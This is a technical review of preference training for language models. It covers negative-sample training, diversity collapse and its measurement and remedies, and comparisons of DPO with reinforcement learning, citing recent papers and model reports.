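Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved with wrong answers alone, though less than with both kinds, and it did best on new problems when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on wrong answers and eventually wrote garbled characters, much like a model after gradient ascent. Whether training on wrong answers alone works therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

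### Why on-policy sampling helps

Unlearning uses a fixed list of answers, so an answer stays in the training data however unlikely it becomes. In on-policy training, the model has to write a wrong answer before training can push against it. If the answer has probability p, the average push is p(1 − p), the chance of sampling the answer times the size of the push when it is sampled.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Push with a fixed dataset | Average push with on-policy samples |
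|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

On-policy sampling thus has the same effect as NPO's weight, without needing an explicit weight in the loss. Zhu and colleagues also used PPO's clip, which limits how much training on a batch can lower the probability of any one token.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about old samples in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. REINFORCE is the simplest form of reinforcement learning, in which each answer's update is proportional to its reward. They trained Llama 3 8B on stored answers to school mathematics problems. With plain REINFORCE, the model became considerably worse as it moved away from the model that had written the answers. With PPO, it stopped improving. DPO did better, but not as well as their own method, TOPR.

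TOPR leaves the updates for correct answers at full strength and multiplies those for wrong answers by

min(π / μ, 1)

where μ is the probability of the answer under the model that wrote it. A stored answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets one hundredth of the push, which is about how often the current model would have written it by comparison. If μ is the reference model, NPO with β = 1 behaves almost the same way, since its weight is roughly 2π/π_ref once the answer has become rare. With the usual β of 0.1, NPO keeps pushing for much longer.

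More recent work supports this account. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) finds that some training against old wrong answers improves results on new problems, but that reusing them repeatedly can make the model drift persistently. It proposes leaving the updates unchanged while an answer is still fairly likely and weakening them exponentially as the answer becomes unlikely. *BAPO* (2025) addresses a related imbalance, in which wrong answers outnumber right ones and dominate the updates. It restores the balance by adjusting PPO's clipping range during training.

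On-policy sampling is probably only part of the explanation, because the two tasks also differ in whether there is a correct alternative to the rejected answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 97% of the test problems when given 256 attempts at each, so suppressing its mistakes often moves probability to a correct solution. When a model has to forget an invented author, there is no correct answer for the probability to move to.

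On-policy sampling does not guarantee stability either, since Qwen3-8B-Base still produced garbled output. Each mistake becomes rarer in the training data as the model learns to avoid it, but a model that keeps making new mistakes keeps being trained against them. Tang and colleagues suggest that these updates steadily move probability away from likely tokens until the model produces irrelevant ones. Researchers could separate the causes by training one model on fresh wrong answers and another on a fixed set of wrong answers to the same problems, with no correct answers in either run.

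### Negative updates in DPO and PPO

Results from training on rejected answers alone may not carry over to methods that also use good answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by separating the updates from good answers and from rejected ones. They took the answers a model gave at the end of training, went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether each part of the next update would make those answers more or less likely.

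With NPO on TOFU, the updates moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, although the data contained no examples of what to say instead. Making an answer less likely therefore moves the model towards particular other answers, as the squeezing effect would predict. The calculation doesn't show whether the final answers are any good, because it uses them as the target whatever their quality.

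In DPO, the updates towards chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from another dataset, the updates against rejected responses at first moved the model away from its final answers, and only later towards them. Those early updates were still useful, since removing them lowered the model's win rate. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates consistently moved the model away from its final answers and roughly offset the positive ones, which may keep the model trying alternatives.

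Based on these results, the researchers designed a version of DPO that starts with more weight on the chosen responses and gradually shifts it to the rejected ones. It beat standard DPO on the models they tested, with three runs each, but it adds two settings to tune, the points at which the shift begins and ends.

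## Loss of variety in the answers

Preference training can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the rewards are accurate and every update works as intended. This diversity collapse hardly matters for a question with one short correct answer, but it matters more to someone who wants ten story ideas, or to a developer who samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the most common one, since identical samples add no information.

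### How narrow the target is

RLHF and DPO aim at the same best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, as in the derivation of DPO. In the toy case from the first section, where A and B are equally good, C is mediocre and D is wrong, this gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
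| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.005 | about 0 |

The training is meant to remove C and D. A and B keep their old ratio of 2.5 to 1 at any β because their rewards are equal. But a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If B's reward were 1.5 instead of 2, A would be 4 times as likely as B at β = 1 and 371 times as likely at β = 0.1.

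GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study this optimum in general. For any two responses to the same prompt,

log (π(y₁) / π(y₂)) = log (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂) / β

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other with β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting.

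The formula also means that a response that starts out less likely than another with the same reward stays less likely. To be as likely as A at β = 0.1, B would need a reward that is higher by 0.1 × log 2.5, or 0.09. At β = 0.02, the same difference in reward would make B 39 times as likely as A. A policy therefore uses both answers about equally only if B's reward exceeds A's by almost exactly β × log 2.5.

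GX-Chen and colleagues find that the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more than the order of the two models in the KL divergence, which many researchers have blamed for the loss of variety. Those researchers expected that swapping the models would make the policy cover more responses, but the ratio of A to B would still be 2.5 to 1. The paper's title is slightly overstated, though, because when the rewards are equal, the optimum is no narrower among the good answers than the reference model was.

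Small differences in reward can also come from disagreement between raters. In the earlier example of two summaries, four of seven raters preferred the first, so its reward is 0.29 higher. If the two start out equally likely, the best policy produces the majority's favourite 57% of the time at β = 1 but 95% of the time at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues called this effect "preference collapse" in 2024. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) summarises their result as showing that optimisation with a KL penalty tends to amplify the kind of response the majority prefers.

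### Why training can overshoot the target

Training can also reduce variety among equally good answers, which the formula for the optimum does not predict. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

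*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation. The simplest form of reinforcement learning gives more likely responses a stronger push. In the toy case, A and B both beat the average reward by 0.5, but the push is 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B. One step of size 1 raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 2.5 to 2.9, and the next step favours A even more.

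Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under any method that maximises expected reward. This seems too strong when there is a KL penalty, because the optimum then has a fixed ratio and the penalty pulls the policy back towards it. A weak penalty does this slowly, which may be why it did not restore the balance before training ended in the runs with 1 and 2, where the KL weights ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

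### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers usually sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use four measures:

| Measure | What it captures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | Distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length | Higher means more varied wording |
| SBERT distance | Average difference in meaning between pairs of responses, from a network that turns text into vectors | 0 means identical |
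| NLI diversity | Whether the responses imply or contradict one another | 0 means they imply one another; above 1 means they tend to contradict |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different responses | 1 means all the same; with 16 samples, 16 means all different |

Suppose 16 responses fall into two groups, with identical text inside each group and nothing in common between the groups. If each group has eight responses, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If one group has 15 responses and the other has one, the distance is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26. Both measures use the same vectors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

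Kirk and colleagues published an influential early measurement of this loss in 2024. Karouzos and colleagues report that Kirk's group found RLHF reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and between responses to different prompts. Some later papers attributed the loss to DPO, others to the reward step or SFT.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible for the loss of variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, story writing and contested questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 responses to each prompt.

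The checkpoints belong to three lines. Models in the Think line reason in writing before they answer. Their training began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, followed by DPO on delta pairs and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. Their training started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and added a second round of SFT on data from more sources, followed by separate DPO and reinforcement learning. The developers trained the RL-Zero line by applying reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model.

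The table shows how each stage changed the average SBERT distance, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct line's 38% loss after its second round of SFT is a partial recovery, since its starting point had already lost 62%. The researchers think the broader data helped, but acknowledge that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrowed model.

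DPO then removed more than a third of the variety that the Instruct model had left, compared with about a tenth in the Think line. Preference training seems to narrow a model that still has variety to lose. But it can't be the main cause in the Think line, where imitating two teachers caused nearly all the loss before any preference data was used. This fits the formula for the optimum, since a policy inherits the proportions of its reference model. If SFT has already made B rare, we have no reason to expect preference training to bring it back.

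The comparison can't show how much variety DPO would remove on its own, because it always came after SFT and the two lines used different pairs. The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety, because these models also changed much less in other ways. They solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the final Think model. Their stories were judged about as good as the pretrained model's, while those of the final Think and Instruct models won 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model's.

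Variety of wording can increase while variety of meaning falls. On the story-writing task, the Think line's EAD, which measures distinct words and phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its SBERT distance, which measures differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final models told much the same story in different words. A team that tracked only EAD would have concluded that variety had improved.

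### Removing wrong answers

Some of the lost variety was undesirable, since a model that gives 16 different wrong answers to a problem has variety that better training should remove. To separate this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measure the SBERT distance twice, first among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones, on prompts where the model gave at least two correct responses.

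On GSM8K, the average distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second fall can't come from removing mistakes, so it reflects real narrowing. The researchers report the share of the total loss that real narrowing explains:

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
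| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

These shares are rough. The averages in the paper's appendix imply about 70% for GSM8K and 65% for MBPP, though the order of the tasks stays the same. The calculation also compares different sets of problems, because a weak model gives two correct answers only to the easier ones. It works only where a program can check the answers, so nobody can say how much of the loss was an improvement for stories and questions of value, where variety matters most.

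Preference training thus explains only part of the measured loss, and part of the loss is not a fault. The real narrowing still reduces what a model gains from voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Voting over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's GSM8K score by 24 points but the final Think model's by only 0.4. That is partly because the Think model had little room to improve, but the same pattern appeared between models of equal accuracy. Of two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception.

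The researchers also tried switching off the Think models' written reasoning, and report that this did not restore variety. Their figures support this for most tasks, but on the three summarisation tasks the final model's SBERT distance roughly doubled. Its summaries also became much worse, with the win rate against reference summaries falling from 98% to 50% on one set of news articles, so the extra variety may have consisted largely of poor summaries.

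### Do raters favour familiar text?

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes that the loss of variety comes from the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, even a perfect reward model would learn to reward typical text.

The paper tests this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Its researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the response that a pretrained model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. They modelled the reward as

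r = r_true + α × log π_ref

where a positive α means that raters reward typicality. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy raises the reference probabilities to a power:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

In the toy case, the ratio of A to B would no longer stay at 2.5 to 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the power is 1.57 and the ratio becomes 4.2 to 1. With β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 and the ratio is over 460 to 1. When two answers are equal in quality, the more typical one gains probability, and with a small β the model almost always produces it over the other.

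The evidence that the bias exists is fairly good, but its size in real training is uncertain. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the same bias would give a power of only about 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would barely change the ratio. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, so raters may be rewarding a real advantage that the correctness ratings don't measure.

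This explanation can't directly account for the Think line either, because that line lost most of its variety before DPO. It is better seen as one reason preference training narrows a model more than differences in quality would justify.

### Default collapse and lost steerability

A model that always gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give others on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. In default collapse, the model expresses one perspective whenever the prompt doesn't ask for another. In steerability loss, it also fails to take a different perspective when told to.

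They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers reflect opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained separate copies of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and tested DPO and RLHF on one of these models each.

With SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. With more training, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side, even when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss worse. (In this paper, unlike the usual convention, a larger β means a weaker penalty.) Models lost this ability later in free-form answers, and some that no longer picked the other side's option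 could still argue for that side in their own words.

The models had mostly not learned to refuse. They also increasingly misidentified which of the two answers expressed a given side. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on that recognition task alone. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may explain some of this recovery.

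The training was deliberately extreme, because every example served a single goal. Developers of real products mix many goals, so the experiment doesn't show how much steerability their models have lost. It does show that a test of default answers can miss a loss of steerability, which is the more serious problem, and that fixing either the default answers or the steerability may not affect the other.

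### Comparing the remedies

Some developers change the preference pairs. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) runs DPO with chosen responses that are unusual and above a quality threshold, which trains the policy towards variety as well as quality. The best comparison comes from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which uses DivPO as a baseline for its own method, MoDA.

MoDA is a form of GRPO in which the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, given by simple instructions such as "You are role 3". Each answer is rewarded for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold set for that prompt. Without this condition, the model could get the reward for irrelevant text. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. When the prompt doesn't include a role,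 the model gives an ordinary single answer.

Other methods change the reward. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, picks the most probable good answer as an anchor and raises the rewards of the other good answers just enough that the optimal policy gives all of them, including the anchor, equal probability. In the toy case with β = 1, B's reward would rise from 2 to 2.92, and the optimal policy would give A and B 46% each. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced models that gave both answers about equally often.

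Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the group of samples. At equilibrium, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO ended up reaching only one, while one trained with this method reached all four. But the method can give mediocre answers too much probability. If the toy case's wrong answer had a reward of zero, the policy would give A and B 40% each and the mediocre C 20%, compared with 9% for C under the usual formula at β = 1. Identical answers are also hard to count when they are whole paragraphs.

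*Verbalized Sampling* needs no training, only a different prompt. It prompts the model for five answers and their probabilities, instead of asking for one answer five times. The reasoning is that a narrowed model tends to repeat its most likely joke about coffee, but its most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones. The table compares the measured effects. Its rows use different models, tests and scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

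| Method and comparison | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| MoDA against DivPO | SBERT distance 0.274 → 0.482 | 7.0 points higher on general ability |
| MARA with the KL models swapped, against GRPO | Distinct kinds of answer 3.96 → 4.62; distance in meaning unchanged at 0.193 | Score from a separate reward model 1.32 → 1.60 |
| Asking for five answers, against asking for one | Poems 11.4 → 18.3; jokes 30.0 → 58.8 | 2.2 points lower in small models, 1.1 in large ones |
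| Asking for five answers with probabilities | Poems 11.4 → 21.9; jokes 30.0 → 62.5 | 4.3 points lower in small models, 2.7 in large ones |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | Poems 11.4 → 25.8; jokes 30.0 → 62.9 | 0.1 points lower in small models, 1.6 higher in large ones |

MoDA has the largest gain from training, with no loss of general ability. DivPO didn't lose general ability either, scoring about three points above the original model. But MoDA's lead in variety comes partly from the choice of test, because the training rewarded distance between text vectors and the main test measured that distance with a similar network. MARA's results on chat are mixed. Its gain in distinct answers was less than two standard errors, and its answers were no further apart in meaning than GRPO's.

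For jokes, most of the benefit of verbalized sampling came from just asking for a list. People who compared pairs of outputs also saw this, rating jokes 1.83 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) when the model was asked for one at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for a list, and 3.01 when it was asked for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

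Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time cannot solve diversity collapse on their own. Their experiments support this for switching off written reasoning, but they did not test prompts that ask for several answers. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that such prompts recovered about two thirds of a pretrained model's variety, and much of that variety therefore seems to survive training. It is less clear whether this works for contested questions, because a model that has lost its steerability may be unable to supply the missing views in any format.

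If a model is already trained, the obvious first step is to ask it for a list of answers. For a new model, the Olmo 3 results suggest starting with SFT data from more than two teachers. After every training stage, a team can sample 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and measure how much they differ in meaning as well as wording. Where a program can check the answers, the team can repeat the measurement on the correct ones. Asking the model to argue for a view it doesn't take by default would also reveal a loss of steerability while the team can still return to an earlier checkpoint.

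## Choosing between reinforcement learning and DPO

RLHF and DPO often produce different models in practice, although both are designed to find the same best policy, so cost is not the only consideration when choosing between them. Several recent projects use both.

### When the two methods give the same model

Reinforcement learning and DPO reach the same policy if judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the best distribution over responses, and the comparisons cover the responses that the policy might learn to write.

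A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't meet the second condition exactly. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

The third condition matters more for DPO than for RLHF. RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so it penalises a policy that drifts towards unfamiliar text, even if the reward model scores that text wrongly. DPO's loss barely changes when the policy drifts outside the dataset. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO therefore needs strong coverage, meaning that no policy training could produce makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. Even strong coverage is not enough if the policy can't represent the right rewards.

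### How DPO can reverse a preference

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, among the implicit rewards the policy can express, DPO picks those whose predicted win rates come closest to the true ones. DPO weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true rewards, these frequencies don't matter, because a perfect fit exists. If it can't, which comparisons DPO gets right depends on the frequencies.

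Their example has three responses with rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, in that order. At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Training can favour the middling response over the best one, or the reverse, but it can't raise both equally.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. The implicit rewards of these two differ by β × θ, and their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets θ to about 1/β. Since θ is now positive, the best response becomes less likely. The table gives the results for β = 1, with unlimited comparisons and no labelling errors.

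| Training | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middling against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly best against middling | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the correct rewards | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO has reversed the order of the top two responses and lowered the average reward below its starting value. The reference model covers all three responses equally, so poor coverage did not cause this. RLHF with a correct reward model can't end up below the starting value, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

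A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often reversals happen in language models. But it is another reason to worry about datasets in which mediocre answers mostly beat terrible ones.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ:

loss = −log σ(margin + δ_chosen − δ_rejected) + λ × ‖average of δ × gradient of log π_ref‖²

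The δ values represent the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Unrestricted, they could fit every label without any change to the policy, so the second term limits them to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF policy. In the example, this forces the best and middling responses to share the same δ. Setting that δ to 1.5 and θ to −0.5 then reproduces the rewards 2, 1 and 0 exactly, whichever pairs are most common. The best response gets a probability of 51%, still below RLHF's 67%, because the method uses an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy hardly changes.

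Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general chat dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPOP and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's 14-point gain from chat data is surprisingly large and needs replication. The main comparisons include only direct methods, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap to reinforcement learning.

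### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the reference model. They require the best RLHF policy to give every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for that policy, this means

log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) > −(r_chosen − r_rejected) / β

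Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, so the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's is about −3. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response's reward is 0.2 higher, RLHF's best policy raises this difference by only 0.2/0.1 = 2, to −1, and is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. DPO's loss also falls as the difference rises from −3 towards zero, although the policy still favours the rejected response. According to the paper, DPO's updates weaken as the difference rises, so many pairs get stuck with the rejected response still more likely.

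The condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The researchers then deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40% of the data, and the failure rate rose to 53, 57 and 60%, respectively. DPO with these reference models won 15 to 17% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length. Their method, constrained preference optimisation, requires a larger margin that depends on the reference probabilities. It won 24 to 28% of comparisons.

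The failure rate is weaker evidence against the equivalence than it looks. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals the true difference in reward. In the example, the log-probability difference is then −1, the same as in RLHF. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds either way. Their argument relies on DPO increasing this difference without limit, which can happen when each pair has only one label. But DPO would then also differ from RLHF on the pairs that satisfy the condition.

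The rate probably reflects length too, since longer responses have lower total probabilities. The reference model's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward was 0.20. The condition therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reference model already gave the chosen response a higher total probability, so a rate near one half is unsurprising. The practical advice to start DPO from a good SFT model doesn't depend on this argument.

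### Direct comparisons

The DPO paper's experiments favoured DPO, but two larger studies soon found the opposite. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that a carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO on every task tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a smaller advantage for PPO of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tests. In the same study, better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, so the data mattered more than the algorithm.

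*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, compares DPO on a fixed dataset (offline DPO) with a version of online DPO that generates new pairs for every batch. For the offline data, 24 models answered each prompt and an AI judge scored their responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. In online DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the best and worst form the pair for the next update.

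They applied both methods to the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, and separately trained the same model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. IFEval and Multi-IF test whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
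| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO roughly matched reinforcement learning on a task well suited to verifiable rewards, although its judge scored only general quality and ran no checks. Offline DPO achieved much less. The runs used different prompts and rewards, and the reinforcement learning run also covered mathematics, code and other subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

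Across a broader set of tests, the two kinds of DPO scored closer together. From an intermediate checkpoint that averaged 51.4, offline DPO raised the average to 54.0, online DPO to 54.6, and offline followed by online DPO to 55.4. Adding offline pairs to every online batch raised it to 55.5. On the final checkpoints, online DPO alone did as well as this mixture, so the developers chose it because it was simpler.

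In one set of runs, a bug caused all the "online" responses to come from the model as it was before training rather than from the current policy. The best of these runs still gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO from the same checkpoint. Part of the benefit of online DPO may therefore come from using the model's own responses rather than from constantly refreshing them. The offline data also used a different judge, which could explain some of the difference.

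At 70 billion parameters, the results depended on what the team wanted. All these runs started after reinforcement learning.

| | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

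Online DPO learns only from responses that the policy writes. Reinforcement learning had made this model terse, so online sampling probably produced few long answers to reinforce, whereas the offline pairs contained answers from other models. Some of the gain in chat may also come from length, since AI judges can favour longer answers.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

It is puzzling that training a reward model first should help, since the reward model contains no information that wasn't in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) considers several explanations and finds most support for a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary may require a simpler rule than writing one, and a simpler rule takes less data to learn. If so, reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are best under some simple reward,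 while offline DPO searches among all policies. In the paper's experiments, online training lost its advantage when the summaries were only two words long, which removes most of the difficulty of writing them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. A policy trained with a DPO-style loss can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. In one test, such a model learned to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once, although it couldn't produce one. Implicit rewards still generalise worse than those of a separate reward model, but the paper finds that this is because they rely more heavily on the exact words of a response.

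*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on how the reward model and the policy are misspecified. This fits the mixed experimental results better than the claim that reinforcement learning is always superior.

### What each method costs

| Method | Models in use during training | New responses | Main settings to tune |
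|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, plus the reference model unless its log-probabilities are stored | None | β, learning rate, number of passes |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model and judge | Several per prompt | The same, plus the number of samples and the judge |
| GRPO | Policy and a reward model or checker, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty | Several per prompt | Learning rate, group size, clipping range, KL weight |
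| PPO | Policy, value model, reference model and reward model | At least one per prompt | The same as GRPO except for group size, plus the value model's settings |

Sampling and judging can take far more compute than everything else in training. Thomson Reuters trained Thomson, its model for legal, tax and news work, with both DPO and reinforcement learning. For the large version, the hardware figures in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 1,000 GPU-hours for DPO and about 50,500 for reinforcement learning, including the GPUs that ran the judges. The two stages did different amounts of work, so this 50-to-1 ratio doesn't show how much compute each method would need to reach equal results.

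Offline DPO takes little compute only if the preference data already exists. For Apertus, the 24 models wrote 6.2 million responses, and the judge scored each on four criteria, for about 25 million judgments in total. The online run for the 8-billion-parameter model needed 2.9 million responses with one judgment each. But a team can reuse an offline dataset, and the Apertus developers have released theirs. Their online runs took under 12 hours each, on 24 nodes for the smaller model and 144 for the larger.

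Tuning makes every method more expensive. Xu and colleagues ran 60 combinations of settings for standard offline DPO and 22 for the length-normalised version. The best length-normalised run gained 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the best standard run. The best online settings for the small model failed on a 70-billion-parameter model, where the average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β avoided this.

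### The order of stages in recent models

| Model | Main stages |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | SFT, offline DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | SFT, reinforcement learning, online DPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | SFT, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | Further pretraining, two stages of offline DPO, two of reinforcement learning |

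Olmo 3's developers used DPO to improve the model before reinforcement learning, and their delta pairs helped where further imitation did harm.

Reinforcement learning is resource-intensive, and the Thomson developers found that preference pairs needed fewer resources to teach the model its name, the required output formats and habits such as searching before answering. In some pairs from the second DPO stage, for example, the preferred response was a search request and the rejected one was an answer that the model had written without searching, often with invented citations.

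Thomson's training skipped a separate SFT stage because SFT quickly damaged general abilities in tests, while DPO did less harm. But Thomson started from Qwen3.5-397B, which had already learned to follow instructions, and its further pretraining included some instruction data. The DPO loss also contained an SFT term, with a large weight for data with strict facts or formats and a small or zero weight for style and refusals, where many answers could be equally good. The recipe is therefore not evidence that a team starting from a purely pretrained model can skip SFT.

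After the first DPO stage, scores rose by about 9% on multilingual tests and 5% on reasoning, but fell by about 3% on both coding and writing. To check whether DPO had left enough variety for reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues drew several responses to each prompt and recorded the highest reward. On four groups of tasks that DPO had not used, the policy did better after DPO than before it at every number of samples. A policy that had narrowed too far would have gained little from extra samples. However, the test compares starting points for reinforcement learning, not finished runs.

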